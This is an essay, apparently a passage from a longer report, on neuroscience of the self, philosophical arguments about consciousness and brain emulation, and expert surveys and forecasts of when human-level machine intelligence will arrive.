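Stimulating the brain gives better evidence about location. *Stimulating illusory own-body perceptions* (2002), by Olaf Blanke and colleagues, describes a 43-year-old woman undergoing tests for epilepsy surgery. She repeatedly had out-of-body experiences when the team passed a current through her right angular gyrus, near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes. "I see myself lying in bed, from above," she told them, according to Swissinfo. Stimulation there also made her arms and legs seem to change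 shape and her whole body seem to move. The team suggested that her brain was failing to combine signals about touch and posture with signals about balance. *The out-of-body experience* reviews other evidence for this explanation, but Blanke's original result came from one patient.

Dian Lyu, Josef Parvizi and colleagues at Stanford studied nine patients for *Causal evidence for the processing of bodily self in the anterior precuneus* (2023). The precuneus is on the inner surface of the parietal lobe, where the two hemispheres face each other. The work began with a patient who felt detached from himself during seizures that started there. Scientific American reports that stimulating the front part of the precuneus in eight more people made them feel dizzy, unfocused, afloat or detached from themselves. Some compared it to taking psychedelics. According to Medical Xpress (2023), stimulation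 on the right tended to produce a pleasant floating feeling and stimulation on the left an unpleasant falling one, and Parvizi said he had no idea why.

These sites have little to do with remembering one's own life. When patients recalled events from their lives, the sites that altered the bodily self showed no response, according to a conference abstract with the same title, *Causal evidence for the processing of bodily self in the anterior precuneus*. But the bodily self and memory aren't completely separate. In an experiment described in *An embodied perspective*, people watched lifelike scenes with or without the feeling that a mannequin's body was theirs. When they vividly remembered the scenes a week later, activity in three brain regions, including the precuneus, resembled the original activity more closely if they had felt that the body was theirs.

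Electrically stimulating areas besides the precuneus can also change the bodily self. *Neural bases of the bodily self as revealed by electrical brain stimulation* (2023) combined 42 articles on 221 patients and found that stimulation most consistently altered the bodily self in six areas, including the precuneus, the posterior insula and the hippocampus with the neighbouring amygdala. Such effects are rare. In a separate study with almost the same title, *Neural bases of the bodily self revealed by electrical brain stimulation*, only 78 of 11,004 stimulations (0.7%) in 354 patients disturbed the bodily self. Patients reported changes in body image 29 times, self-location 17 times and sense of agency 15 times.

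In the preprint *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, Lyu, Allen and colleagues (2026) offer a reason for the scatter. They stimulated 660 sites in the precuneus and the nearby cingulate cortex of 63 patients. About 16% of the sites produced a simple sensation or movement in part of the body, and about 13% produced something more complex, such as a feeling of floating or foreboding. About 64% produced nothing that patients could report. Sites that produced an effect were often next to sites that didn't.

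The team then compared sites that produced an experience with silent sites no more than 5 millimetres away in the same person. They sent single pulses into one site and recorded how strongly other regions responded. Sites that produced bodily experiences had stronger connections with the posterior insula, which represents the body. This suggests that a site's connections matter more than its position. But the evidence is best for simple sensations. The complex experiences, which are closer to what people mean by a self, varied too much for the most detailed comparisons.

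### Midline regions and Patient R

Electrodes have been less useful for studying a person's life story, so most evidence comes from brain scans. In a typical experiment, people judge whether a word such as "honest" describes them, then whether it describes someone else. Judgements about oneself usually produce more activity in regions along the brain's midline, especially the medial prefrontal cortex. Scans can show that this activity accompanies such thoughts, but not whether it causes them. *Understanding the neural bases of bodily self-consciousness* describes a similar lack of causal evidence in research on the bodily self.

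If a brain region is essential to the self, a person who loses it should lose some part of the self. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012), in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula*, tested this on a 57-year-old man they call R. In 1980 a viral infection destroyed about 90% of his insula and 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex, along with much of his medial prefrontal cortex. In different theories, each of these regions is essential to self-awareness. R had also lost the hippocampus on both sides and could hardly form new memories, but his intelligence was normal.

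The researchers secretly put black make-up on R's nose. Fifteen minutes later, they sat him in front of a mirror, where he noticed it, wiped it off and wondered how it had got there. He picked himself out of photographs without a mistake, including some taken decades after his memory failed. To test his sense of agency, they varied how much control he had over a moving box and asked him to rate it. His ratings were as accurate as those of healthy people. Like most people, he felt less ticklish when he tickled himself. When asked what it was like to be him, he described himself as a "normal person with a bad memory."

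R's life story was more impaired. He described himself as an introvert, which is how his family remembered him before the illness, but his mother and sister now found him outgoing. Philippi and colleagues suggest that he relies on an old picture of himself because he can't store the experiences that would correct it. He also couldn't smell anything but refused to believe it. He failed to recognise a lemon while blindfolded, then insisted that he could smell it when he saw it.

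R's case is strong evidence that the insula and the anterior cingulate aren't necessary for most self-awareness. The evidence is weaker for the medial prefrontal cortex, because the infection spared some of it on the left, although the remaining tissue looked abnormal. Other regions might have taken over during the three decades before the tests, but people who cared for R reported basic self-awareness within two weeks of the injury. His brainstem, thalamus and posterior midline regions, including the precuneus, were largely intact. His case doesn't show which other regions self-awareness depends on, or whether it depends on any single one.

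### One self or two after split-brain surgery

If the self had a single location, cutting the brain in half should leave it on one side. Surgeons have come close to this since the 1940s by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, to control severe epilepsy. *Intrinsic organization of the corpus callosum* reports that patients seemed much the same after surgery, and that differences became apparent only when Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga found ways to send information to one hemisphere at a time.

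Each hemisphere processes the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) give the example of a patient whose corpus callosum has been cut and who sees the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient says "dog" but draws a fire when asked to draw what was there with the left hand. Neither hemisphere combines the two words. Sperry concluded that the operation leaves two separate conscious experiences, a view that *Hemispheric disparity theory* contrasts with later alternatives.

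*An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* points out that even patients who sometimes have one hand act against their wishes regard it as a misbehaving limb and don't report a second personality. This is weaker evidence for a single self than it appears, because if there were a second subject in the right hemisphere, the hemisphere that produces the patient's answers might have no information about it.

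Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged Sperry's view with better evidence in *Split brain* (2017). Their two patients couldn't compare images on opposite sides of the visual field, as the classic account predicts. But they could report, in words or with either hand, whether something had appeared anywhere in the field. In *The Split-Brain Phenomenon Revisited* (2017), Pinto, de Haan and Lamme call this "conscious unity, split perception", meaning that one person receives two streams of information and can't combine them. Pinto, Villa and colleagues again concluded in *Visual integration across fixation* (2023) that conscious processes remain unified.

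Gazzaniga and Lukas Volz suspect cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere makes a small movement, such as a shift of the eyes, that the other notices and uses as a hint. The patients had also had their operations decades earlier, and according to *Discover*, Pinto's team accepted that new links between the hemispheres might have developed since. Both camps then contributed to a joint review, *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020). In its abstract, they agree that the surgery widely disrupts perception and attention but that some functions, such as control of action, seem to stay unified. They still disagree about what this means for consciousness.

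Bekir and colleagues have since tested four new patients. Three had a completely severed corpus callosum. The fourth, BT, had kept about a centimetre of fibres at the back, because the surgeon had to stop when an artery became congested, as UC Santa Barbara reports. In one test, an experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the same spot, either on that hand or on the other one. Bekir and colleagues measured disconnection by subtracting the proportion of correct answers across hands from the proportion on the same hand:

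| Patient | Fibres left | Same hand | Other hand | Disconnection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| NR | None | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0.50 |
| LJ | None | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0.75 |
| TJ | None | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 0.87 |

BT showed no disconnection on any test, which surprised the researchers because textbooks assign his surviving fibres mainly to vision. Brain scans were consistent with the behaviour. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, by Santander, Bekir and colleagues, reports widespread coordination between the hemispheres in patients who had kept some fibres, but severe disruption in those who had kept none. BT was tested about six years after his operation, so his brain may have reorganised itself around the surviving fibres.

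Bekir and colleagues present their three complete cases as evidence against Pinto. The cases confirm the classic findings, but on few trials. NR, for example, named three of five objects placed in his left hand, which the researchers classed as no better than guessing. All three patients had surgery only six months to three years earlier, so the results don't rule out the slow recovery over decades that might explain Pinto's findings.

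All these tests measure how well information passes between the hemispheres. When TJ held an object in her left hand, she said she felt nothing, yet that hand could locate touches on its own fingers perfectly. We can't tell from this result whether a second subject felt the object or whether her brain processed the information without anyone experiencing it. BT's case does show that normal unity can survive with very little connecting tissue, which is hard to explain if unity depends on one central place.

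### Whether the question is badly put

Several philosophers would have expected the search for a location to fail. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume reported that when he looked into himself he found only particular perceptions, such as heat, light or pain, and never a self that had them. He concluded that a mind is a bundle of perceptions.

Daniel Dennett compared the self to a centre of gravity in a 1992 essay. Engineers can calculate an object's centre of gravity and use it to predict when the object will tip over. But it isn't one of the object's parts, and in a ring it lies in the empty middle. Dennett thought a self is likewise a useful abstraction, the main character in the stories people tell about themselves. Asking which neurons it consists of would then be a mistake.

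Thomas Metzinger argued in *Being No One* (2003) that selves do not exist. On his account, the brain builds a self-model, which represents the whole organism, including its body, position and goals. People believe they are selves because they can't recognise this model as a model.

The experiments bear most directly on Metzinger's view. He was a co-author of Lenggenhager's 2007 study, and his account explains why conflicting sights and touches, or a current in the precuneus, can shift where people feel they are. But the results don't establish that selves don't exist. Someone who thinks a self is a living human being can accept all of these results and say they show how human beings come to be wrong about their own bodies.

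Evidence from split-brain patients gives Dennett some support. TJ couldn't arrange coloured blocks into a simple square with her right hand, and she blamed a problem with her vision. Her left hand then completed most of the patterns quickly. Gazzaniga attributes such explanations to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that makes up reasons for behaviour whose causes it doesn't know. R's case complicates Dennett's view, because R had a clear sense of ownership and agency even though his life story was decades out of date. A life story may be important to who someone is, but these bodily parts of the self don't seem to need an accurate one.

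Hume's claim is the hardest to test. He was describing what he found in experience, so discovering a brain region that produces the sense of self wouldn't prove him wrong. Dan Zahavi, a Danish philosopher, disagrees with him and holds that every experience comes with a minimal sense of being one's own. Studies of brain injuries and experiments with electrodes haven't settled the disagreement, because researchers learn about changes in experience from people who can still describe those experiences as theirs.

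Neuroscientists can make progress on ownership, self-location, agency and autobiographical memory without first finding a self, so the failure to find one is poor evidence that brain science has centuries to go. Anyone copying a brain wouldn't need to find a self either, but they would have to reproduce widely spread networks and the body signals that feed them. Whether the copy would be conscious is a separate question.

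## Whether brain data could explain experience

David Chalmers, the philosopher who won the bet with Koch, thinks neuroscientists couldn't say why brain activity feels like something even if they had a complete wiring map of a human brain, recordings of all its neurons and an agreed list of the neural correlates of every experience. His argument is about what an explanation can do, so more data would not answer it.

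### Chalmers's argument

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), Chalmers reasons as follows:

1. To explain a function, scientists only have to describe a mechanism that performs it. A function here is any causal role in producing behaviour.
2. Much of what people call consciousness consists of functions, such as telling stimuli apart, paying attention, controlling behaviour and reporting one's own mental states.
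3. Experience is not a function. Someone who knows how the brain performs all these functions can still sensibly ask why performing them feels like anything.
4. So explaining every function would leave experience unexplained.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Chalmers supports it by comparing consciousness with genes. Biologists explained genes by showing how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on. Anyone who accepts this but still asks why DNA is a gene has misunderstood the word, because a gene is whatever does that job. Chalmers thinks that someone who knows how the brain detects and reports red can still ask why red looks like anything without making that kind of mistake.

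Chalmers calls the problems in the second premise "easy" because scientists know how to approach them, but he expected the details to take "a century or two of difficult empirical work". Counted from 1995, that means 2095 to 2195. Like Miller's "centuries", this estimate is a guess without a calculation. Chalmers gave no date for the hard problem.

Chalmers used the argument against the theories of the day. Francis Crick and Koch had proposed that brain rhythms of 35 to 75 cycles a second underlie consciousness, partly because such rhythms might bind an object's colour and shape. Chalmers answered that this might explain binding but not why bound information is experienced. He made the same objection to Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, the forerunner of the neuronal version. Cleeremans et al. report that researchers are now moving from finding correlates to testing theories, but his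 question would still apply to a workspace theory that passed every test. He thought quantum physics didn't help either, because one can also ask why a quantum process should feel like anything.

In his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers turned this into an argument against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. He asks readers to imagine a zombie, an atom-for-atom copy of a person that behaves identically but has no experience. He argues that if zombies are conceivable without contradiction, they are possible, and the physical facts alone don't guarantee experience. He doesn't think zombies could exist under the actual laws of nature. Critics doubt that being conceivable makes zombies possible. Seth objects in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that imagining something natural laws may forbid teaches us little about the actual world.

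Chalmers wants to treat experience as a basic feature of nature and look for laws that connect it to physical processes. Nineteenth-century physicists accepted electric charge as basic and looked for its laws when they couldn't explain electromagnetism in mechanical terms. Researchers would need brain data to find the laws for experience.

### Three ways to resist it

Some physicalists accept that we don't understand how brain activity relates to experience, but deny that the two are separate things. Ancient astronomers had separate ideas of the morning star and the evening star, and they couldn't have discovered that both were Venus just by thinking about those ideas. "Pain" and some pattern of neural firing may likewise be two ways of thinking about one thing. Chalmers replies that people would still have to accept the link between brain and experience as a basic principle, because they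 couldn't derive it from physics. A physicalist can answer that if the two are the same thing, their identity needs no explanation. This answer may successfully defend physicalism, but it doesn't provide the explanation Chalmers wants.

Illusionists, including Dennett and the philosopher Keith Frankish, deny that experience has the special inner qualities it seems to have. On their view, the brain misrepresents its own activity, and scientists have to explain why people are convinced that these qualities exist. That conviction is a function, so explaining it is one of Chalmers's easy problems.

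Chalmers thinks illusionists avoid the problem by denying what needs explaining. But he also holds that physical laws form a closed system, so a finished neuroscience could explain every word he has written about experience without mentioning experience. His zombie twin, a physical duplicate that has no experience, would write the same papers and be wrong about having it. Illusionists can fairly ask why his conviction is better evidence than the twin's. Still, many people find it harder to believe that pain only seems to hurt than to accept that experience remains unexplained.

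Seth expects the problem to fade as scientists explain why experiences have the properties they do. He argues that the brain constantly predicts the causes of the signals it receives. It uses predictions about the outside world to work out what is there, which fits the way people see objects laid out in space. It uses predictions about the body to help keep the body alive, which fits the way emotions feel good or bad. Chalmers considered this kind of approach in 1995 and called it plausible but limited, because it takes the existence of experience for granted.

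### The comparison with life

Seth's hope has a precedent. Vitalists believed that physical mechanisms could never explain life, and their doubts disappeared once biologists had described the mechanisms. Dennett made this comparison in one of the 26 commentaries that Chalmers answered in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*. Dennett imagined a vitalist who admits that biology can explain growth, reproduction and self-repair but insists that life itself is the hard problem.

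Chalmers says the problem of consciousness differs from the one vitalists raised about life. Vitalists doubted that physical mechanisms could do what living things do, and biologists proved them wrong by finding mechanisms that could. Chalmers already grants that brain mechanisms can perform every function, so finding them wouldn't refute him.

Chalmers is right about that difference, but it doesn't establish his third premise. Dennett's vitalist also grants that all the functions can be explained, and most people today think he is confused. The dispute is over whether Chalmers is confused in the same way. The history of vitalism is a good reason to distrust feelings of mystery, but it doesn't show that this one will go away.

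We can't predict when experience will be explained, because that depends on which view of consciousness is right. Illusionists expect the explanation to come with the rest of brain science. On Chalmers's view, brain data will never be enough unless someone also finds the laws connecting brain activity to experience. The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks human minds can never solve the problem.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

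People could know which systems are conscious without knowing why. Although Chalmers rejects physicalism, he thinks a sufficiently faithful copy of a brain would have the same experiences as the original, whatever its material. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he defends this by supposing the opposite and trying to show that it leads somewhere absurd:

1. Suppose a silicon copy of your brain, with a chip doing the job of each neuron, has no experience.
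2. Surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron would. They then replace the others one by one.
3. Your behaviour never changes, because every part still does its old job.
4. You are conscious at the start and, by assumption, not at the end. Your experience must therefore either vanish suddenly or fade.
5. If it vanishes suddenly, swapping a single neuron can switch off a whole field of experience. No known law of nature works like that.
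6. If it fades, there is a stage at which you see a faint pink while sincerely insisting that you see bright red. You are rational and paying attention, yet wrong about nearly everything you experience.
7. Both outcomes are implausible, so the silicon copy probably is conscious.

In a second version, the copy sees blue where you see red. Somewhere in the series, two brains that differ in at most a tenth of their parts must then have noticeably different experiences. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that tenth in your head as a backup, with a switch. Each time they flipped it, your experience would jump from red to blue or back, but you would notice nothing, because the rest of your brain would receive the same signals as before. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe.

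Chalmers doesn't claim to have proved his conclusion, and the weakest step is the assumption that a rational person would notice such changes. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (2010), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that if the rest of the brain receives exactly the same signals, it isn't absurd for introspection to miss a real change. Ned Block, whom Seth cites, says the argument assumes what it needs to prove. If consciousness depends on what the brain is made of, experience would change during the operation, whether or not the patient noticed.

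The philosopher John Searle imagined a patient who notices himself going blind as chips gradually replace his neurons. He tries to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that the remaining neurons behave exactly as before and the chips do what the replaced neurons did, so nothing in the brain could correspond to the patient's horror.

Others doubt that a chip could do a neuron's job. One of Seth's examples is nitric oxide, a signalling chemical that passes through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Chalmers answers that his principle covers only copies with the right organisation, so it could be true even if silicon can't provide that organisation. But anyone building an emulation still has to know how finely it must match the brain. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably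 enough.

### Storms, circuits and living cells

An emulation running on an ordinary computer is less like a brain than the silicon copy, which has a separate chip for each neuron. In the emulation, processors take turns updating numbers in memory. Chalmers extends his argument to this kind of case. He imagines tiny people replacing the neurons, then gradually taking over one another's jobs until a single clerk keeps written records of every neuron's state. If the records preserved the brain's pattern of cause and effect, he thinks the whole system would be conscious, though not because the clerk is.

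Searle thought that expecting a simulated brain to be conscious confuses a model with the thing modelled. He compared it to expecting a computer simulation of a storm to make someone wet. His point also applies to whole-brain emulations, since they are computer models.

Functionalists, who think consciousness depends on what a system does, answer that simulating some things produces the real thing. A simulated calculator really adds, and consciousness may be more like adding than like rain. Some also say that the storm would feel wet to a simulated person in it, but Seth points out that this assumes simulated people can feel. Searle's example has a similar weakness, because it settles the matter only for someone who already thinks consciousness is like rain. Seth says that simulating consciousness would guarantee real consciousness only if computation is sufficient for it.

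Supporters of integrated information theory make the more specific objection that consciousness depends on how a machine's physical parts affect one another, not on the program it runs. Each part of a conventional computer affects only a few others at a time, so phi, the theory's measure of integrated information, would be close to zero even if the computer ran a perfect emulation. A silicon machine with physical connections like a brain's could have high phi.

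Functionalists reply with the "unfolding argument", which critics discuss in *When philosophical nuance matters*. Engineers can in principle replace a network that has feedback loops with a longer one that has none but gives the same outputs. According to integrated information theory, only the network with feedback loops could be conscious, but no behavioural test could tell them apart. Proponents of the unfolding argument conclude that such a theory isn't scientific, which goes too far because brain measurements in people can support a theory that researchers then apply to machines. But nobody has yet tested phi, so its near-zero value for computers is not strong evidence that emulations would lack experience.

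Seth argues that only living things may be capable of consciousness. Computers are designed to keep software separate from hardware, but he sees no such separation in the brain. Some spikes may help protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging chemicals, which would make signalling part of how the neuron stays alive. Cells also continually rebuild themselves. He thinks the predictions behind experience grew out of this effort to stay alive, so a model of a brain that keeps nothing alive could lack something consciousness requires. Seth presents this as a reason for doubt, not a proof, and allows that life need not be based on carbon.

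Seth's critics ask which property of life consciousness depends on. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Saad, in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, finds that most proposed links between biology and consciousness don't settle whether a machine could be conscious. Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, also doesn't find the case for a biological requirement compelling. A functionalist can add that an emulation could model the cell's chemistry too, though Seth would answer that modelled chemistry doesn't keep anything alive. Every system known to be conscious is alive, which gives Seth's view some support, but each also has a brain that processes information, so the examples fit functionalism as well.

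### What consciousness researchers believe

Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues, in *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state* (2022), surveyed 166 consciousness researchers who attended the field's main conference in 2018 or 2019. These are the shares who answered "definitely yes" or "probably yes":

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Could machines have consciousness? | 67.1% |
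| Would something be left out after all functional and behavioural properties had been explained? | 67.5% |
| Could there be a complete biophysical explanation of consciousness? | 67.3% |
| Are zombies possible, given the laws of physics? | 33.9% |
| Does Mary learn something new? | 89.6% |

In a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a scientist named Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has always lived in a black-and-white room. One day she goes outside and sees colour for the first time. Someone can agree that she learns something without accepting Chalmers's view, because she might only gain a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew.

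If everyone answered both questions, at least a third of the researchers must believe that machines could be conscious and that explaining functions leaves something out. Chalmers holds this combination of views. At least a third must also think that a complete biophysical explanation is possible even though a functional one would fall short. A researcher can therefore accept the hard problem and still think that it can be solved or that machines could be conscious.

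The survey is only a rough measure of expert opinion. Respondents chose to take part, and about 39% were graduate students, while only 12.7% were senior faculty. Francken and colleagues admit that the question about functions was ambiguous, since some people may have taken it to ask whether consciousness has a purpose. The answers also predate today's chatbots, which may have changed people's minds about machines. The typical respondent in Caviola and Saad's more recent survey also thought brain simulations could probably be conscious in principle.

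### A working copy without an explanation

If engineers build a faithful emulation while these disputes continue, talking to it won't settle them. A copy that behaves like the original will say it is conscious whether or not it has experiences, so its saying so isn't evidence either way. Measures such as the perturbational complexity index wouldn't help much either, because a model that reproduced the brain's activity closely enough would also reproduce the brain's score, and researchers have checked the index only on living people. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, calls the direct question of whether AI systems can be conscious intractable at present, because no theory of consciousness is universally accepted.

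None of this prevents whole-brain emulation, because its builders don't need to know why the original brain feels anything. The long wait for neuroscience in Sandberg's model is for the knowledge to interpret a scan, not for a solution to the hard problem. Seth's doubts about consciousness also don't rule out intelligent machines, since he thinks intelligence is about what a system does and accepts that an accurate enough simulation of it may be real intelligence.

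People who hope to escape death by uploading need a working copy that also has experiences. They may have to decide whether to trust the copy before anyone can tell them if it has any.

Our lack of understanding of consciousness could delay the emulation itself if experience depends on a brain process that affects behaviour but that no computer can reproduce. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that conscious mathematical insight involves such a process. Chalmers sees little evidence that neurons do anything uncomputable. If neurons do, the emulation should eventually behave differently from a real brain, and its builders could discover the problem without a theory of consciousness.

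## Surveys and forecasts of human-level machine intelligence

Most forecasts give human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by a date between about 2030 and 2100. Much of that spread comes from how the question is worded.

Researchers gather these forecasts in three ways. Some send one questionnaire to thousands of people who publish on AI. Others recruit a panel, which often includes superforecasters (people who predicted world events unusually well in past tournaments), and question it repeatedly. Others run a website where anyone can enter a forecast and change it later.

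### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

AI Impacts asks respondents about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" when they can do every occupation better and more cheaply. AI Impacts tells respondents to assume that science continues without serious disruption, and to ignore jobs where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The question in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) also includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

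Some respondents name the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. Others give the chance that it will arrive within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. Suppose three people put the chance by 2047 at 90%, 50% and 10%. The average is 50%, so the group's date is 2047, although only one of the three gave that year a 50% chance.

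| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, reports that the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. The expected date has moved earlier in every round. Three moves are not many, but good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they would already have made it. The pattern suggests that the respondents have been slow to react to progress.

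In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which they reposted in 2025, reports that the median answer for a 50% chance was between 2040 and 2050. Researchers now give about the same date for a harder milestone, machines that outperform people at everything.

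### A gap of 69 years

In the 2023 survey, the dates for a 50% chance of reaching the two milestones were 69 years apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on that survey, also gives the dates for a 10% chance, which were 2027 for every task and 2037 for every occupation. In the next round, the gap between the 50% dates fell to 56 years.

There should be no gap in this direction, because occupations are made up of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could also do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues, in a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. But respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption, so this explanation can be true only of people who ignored the instruction.

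Another possible reason is that AI Impacts asks about particular jobs before it asks about all jobs. One of these is a job the respondent expects to be among the last that machines can do, and thinking about it may make full automation seem further away. According to Portfolio, the survey team says it isn't clear why the gap is so large.

Sarma and colleagues report that smaller changes in how researchers frame the question can also shift the answers for a single milestone by 10 to 15 years. Quoting only 2042 or only 2098 therefore gives the result for just one wording. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines both milestones from the 2023 survey and recommends giving a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103.

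### Who answers

For the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues. About 10% replied, and it analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. The response rate in 2023 was 15%. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but it could compare only characteristics it knew about the people it invited, which didn't include their opinions.

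Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the six venues. This could make the forecast dates later. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than people at the companies. Company researchers see new systems first, but they work for firms that raise money on the expectation of rapid progress, so including more of them wouldn't necessarily make the forecast more accurate.

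The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. A more recent poll by Cybernews, a technology news site, gives a rough idea of opinion since then. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the site questioned 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

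In total, 66% think AGI is here or at most five years away, but a "wide range" of tasks is a far lower standard than every task, and 103 people is a small sample. Of all respondents, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% of the sample must hold both views, so some researchers evidently expect the breakthrough soon.

### A panel with trained forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains answers collected from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

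The institute's definition of AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a human professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

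An expert who gave exactly the median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, not 50%. Their overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional chance reached 62.5%, or around 2057 if the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. This is only an illustration, since the two medians may come from different people.

The panel's dates are later than AI Impacts' date of 2042, even though the panel's definition leaves out physical work and allows a machine that costs more than a person. Differences between the respondents probably explain some of the gap. The requirement that most of the panel agree may also contribute, because people may take years to accept that a machine has reached the standard. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between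 experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

Asking people to predict a vote can also cause confusion. The institute had to revise its first report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers noticed that it had presented predictions of how the panel would judge AI progress as the probability of that progress. The AGI question likewise asks people to predict a vote.

### Metaculus

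The forecasting website Metaculus combines its users' predictions and gives recent ones more weight. It has two long-running questions about general AI, and neither requires a machine to do every job.

To count as "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. It must also interpret ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn an old video game. The question about the "first general AI system" requires a longer and harder Turing test, high scores on exam and programming questions, and the ability to assemble a model car from its instructions.

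On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's median forecast for AGI was 23 August 2028 on the easier version of the question (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 on the harder one (about 1,900). Sarma and colleagues report that such forecasts had fallen from about 50 years away to about five, counted from 2025, even with a robotics test included. If their round figure is accurate, the forecast for the harder question has since moved about two years later, from 2030 to 2032.

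Side by side, the definitions explain much of the difference in dates, but not all of it.

| Forecast | What machines must do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass four tests, none of them physical | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass harder tests and assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Superforecasters on the panel, 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work, better than most professionals | 2047, if before 2100 |
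| Experts on the panel, 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2098 |

Forecasters who work from measured trends in AI ability often give earlier dates. In August, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, now expects AI to begin improving itself explosively in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

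### Forecasts that were too fast or too slow

The best-known early forecasts put human-level machine intelligence far too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Promises like this helped cause the "AI winters", periods when funding and confidence collapsed. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the experience made academic researchers wary of predictions, which may be one reason their recent forecasts have been too cautious.

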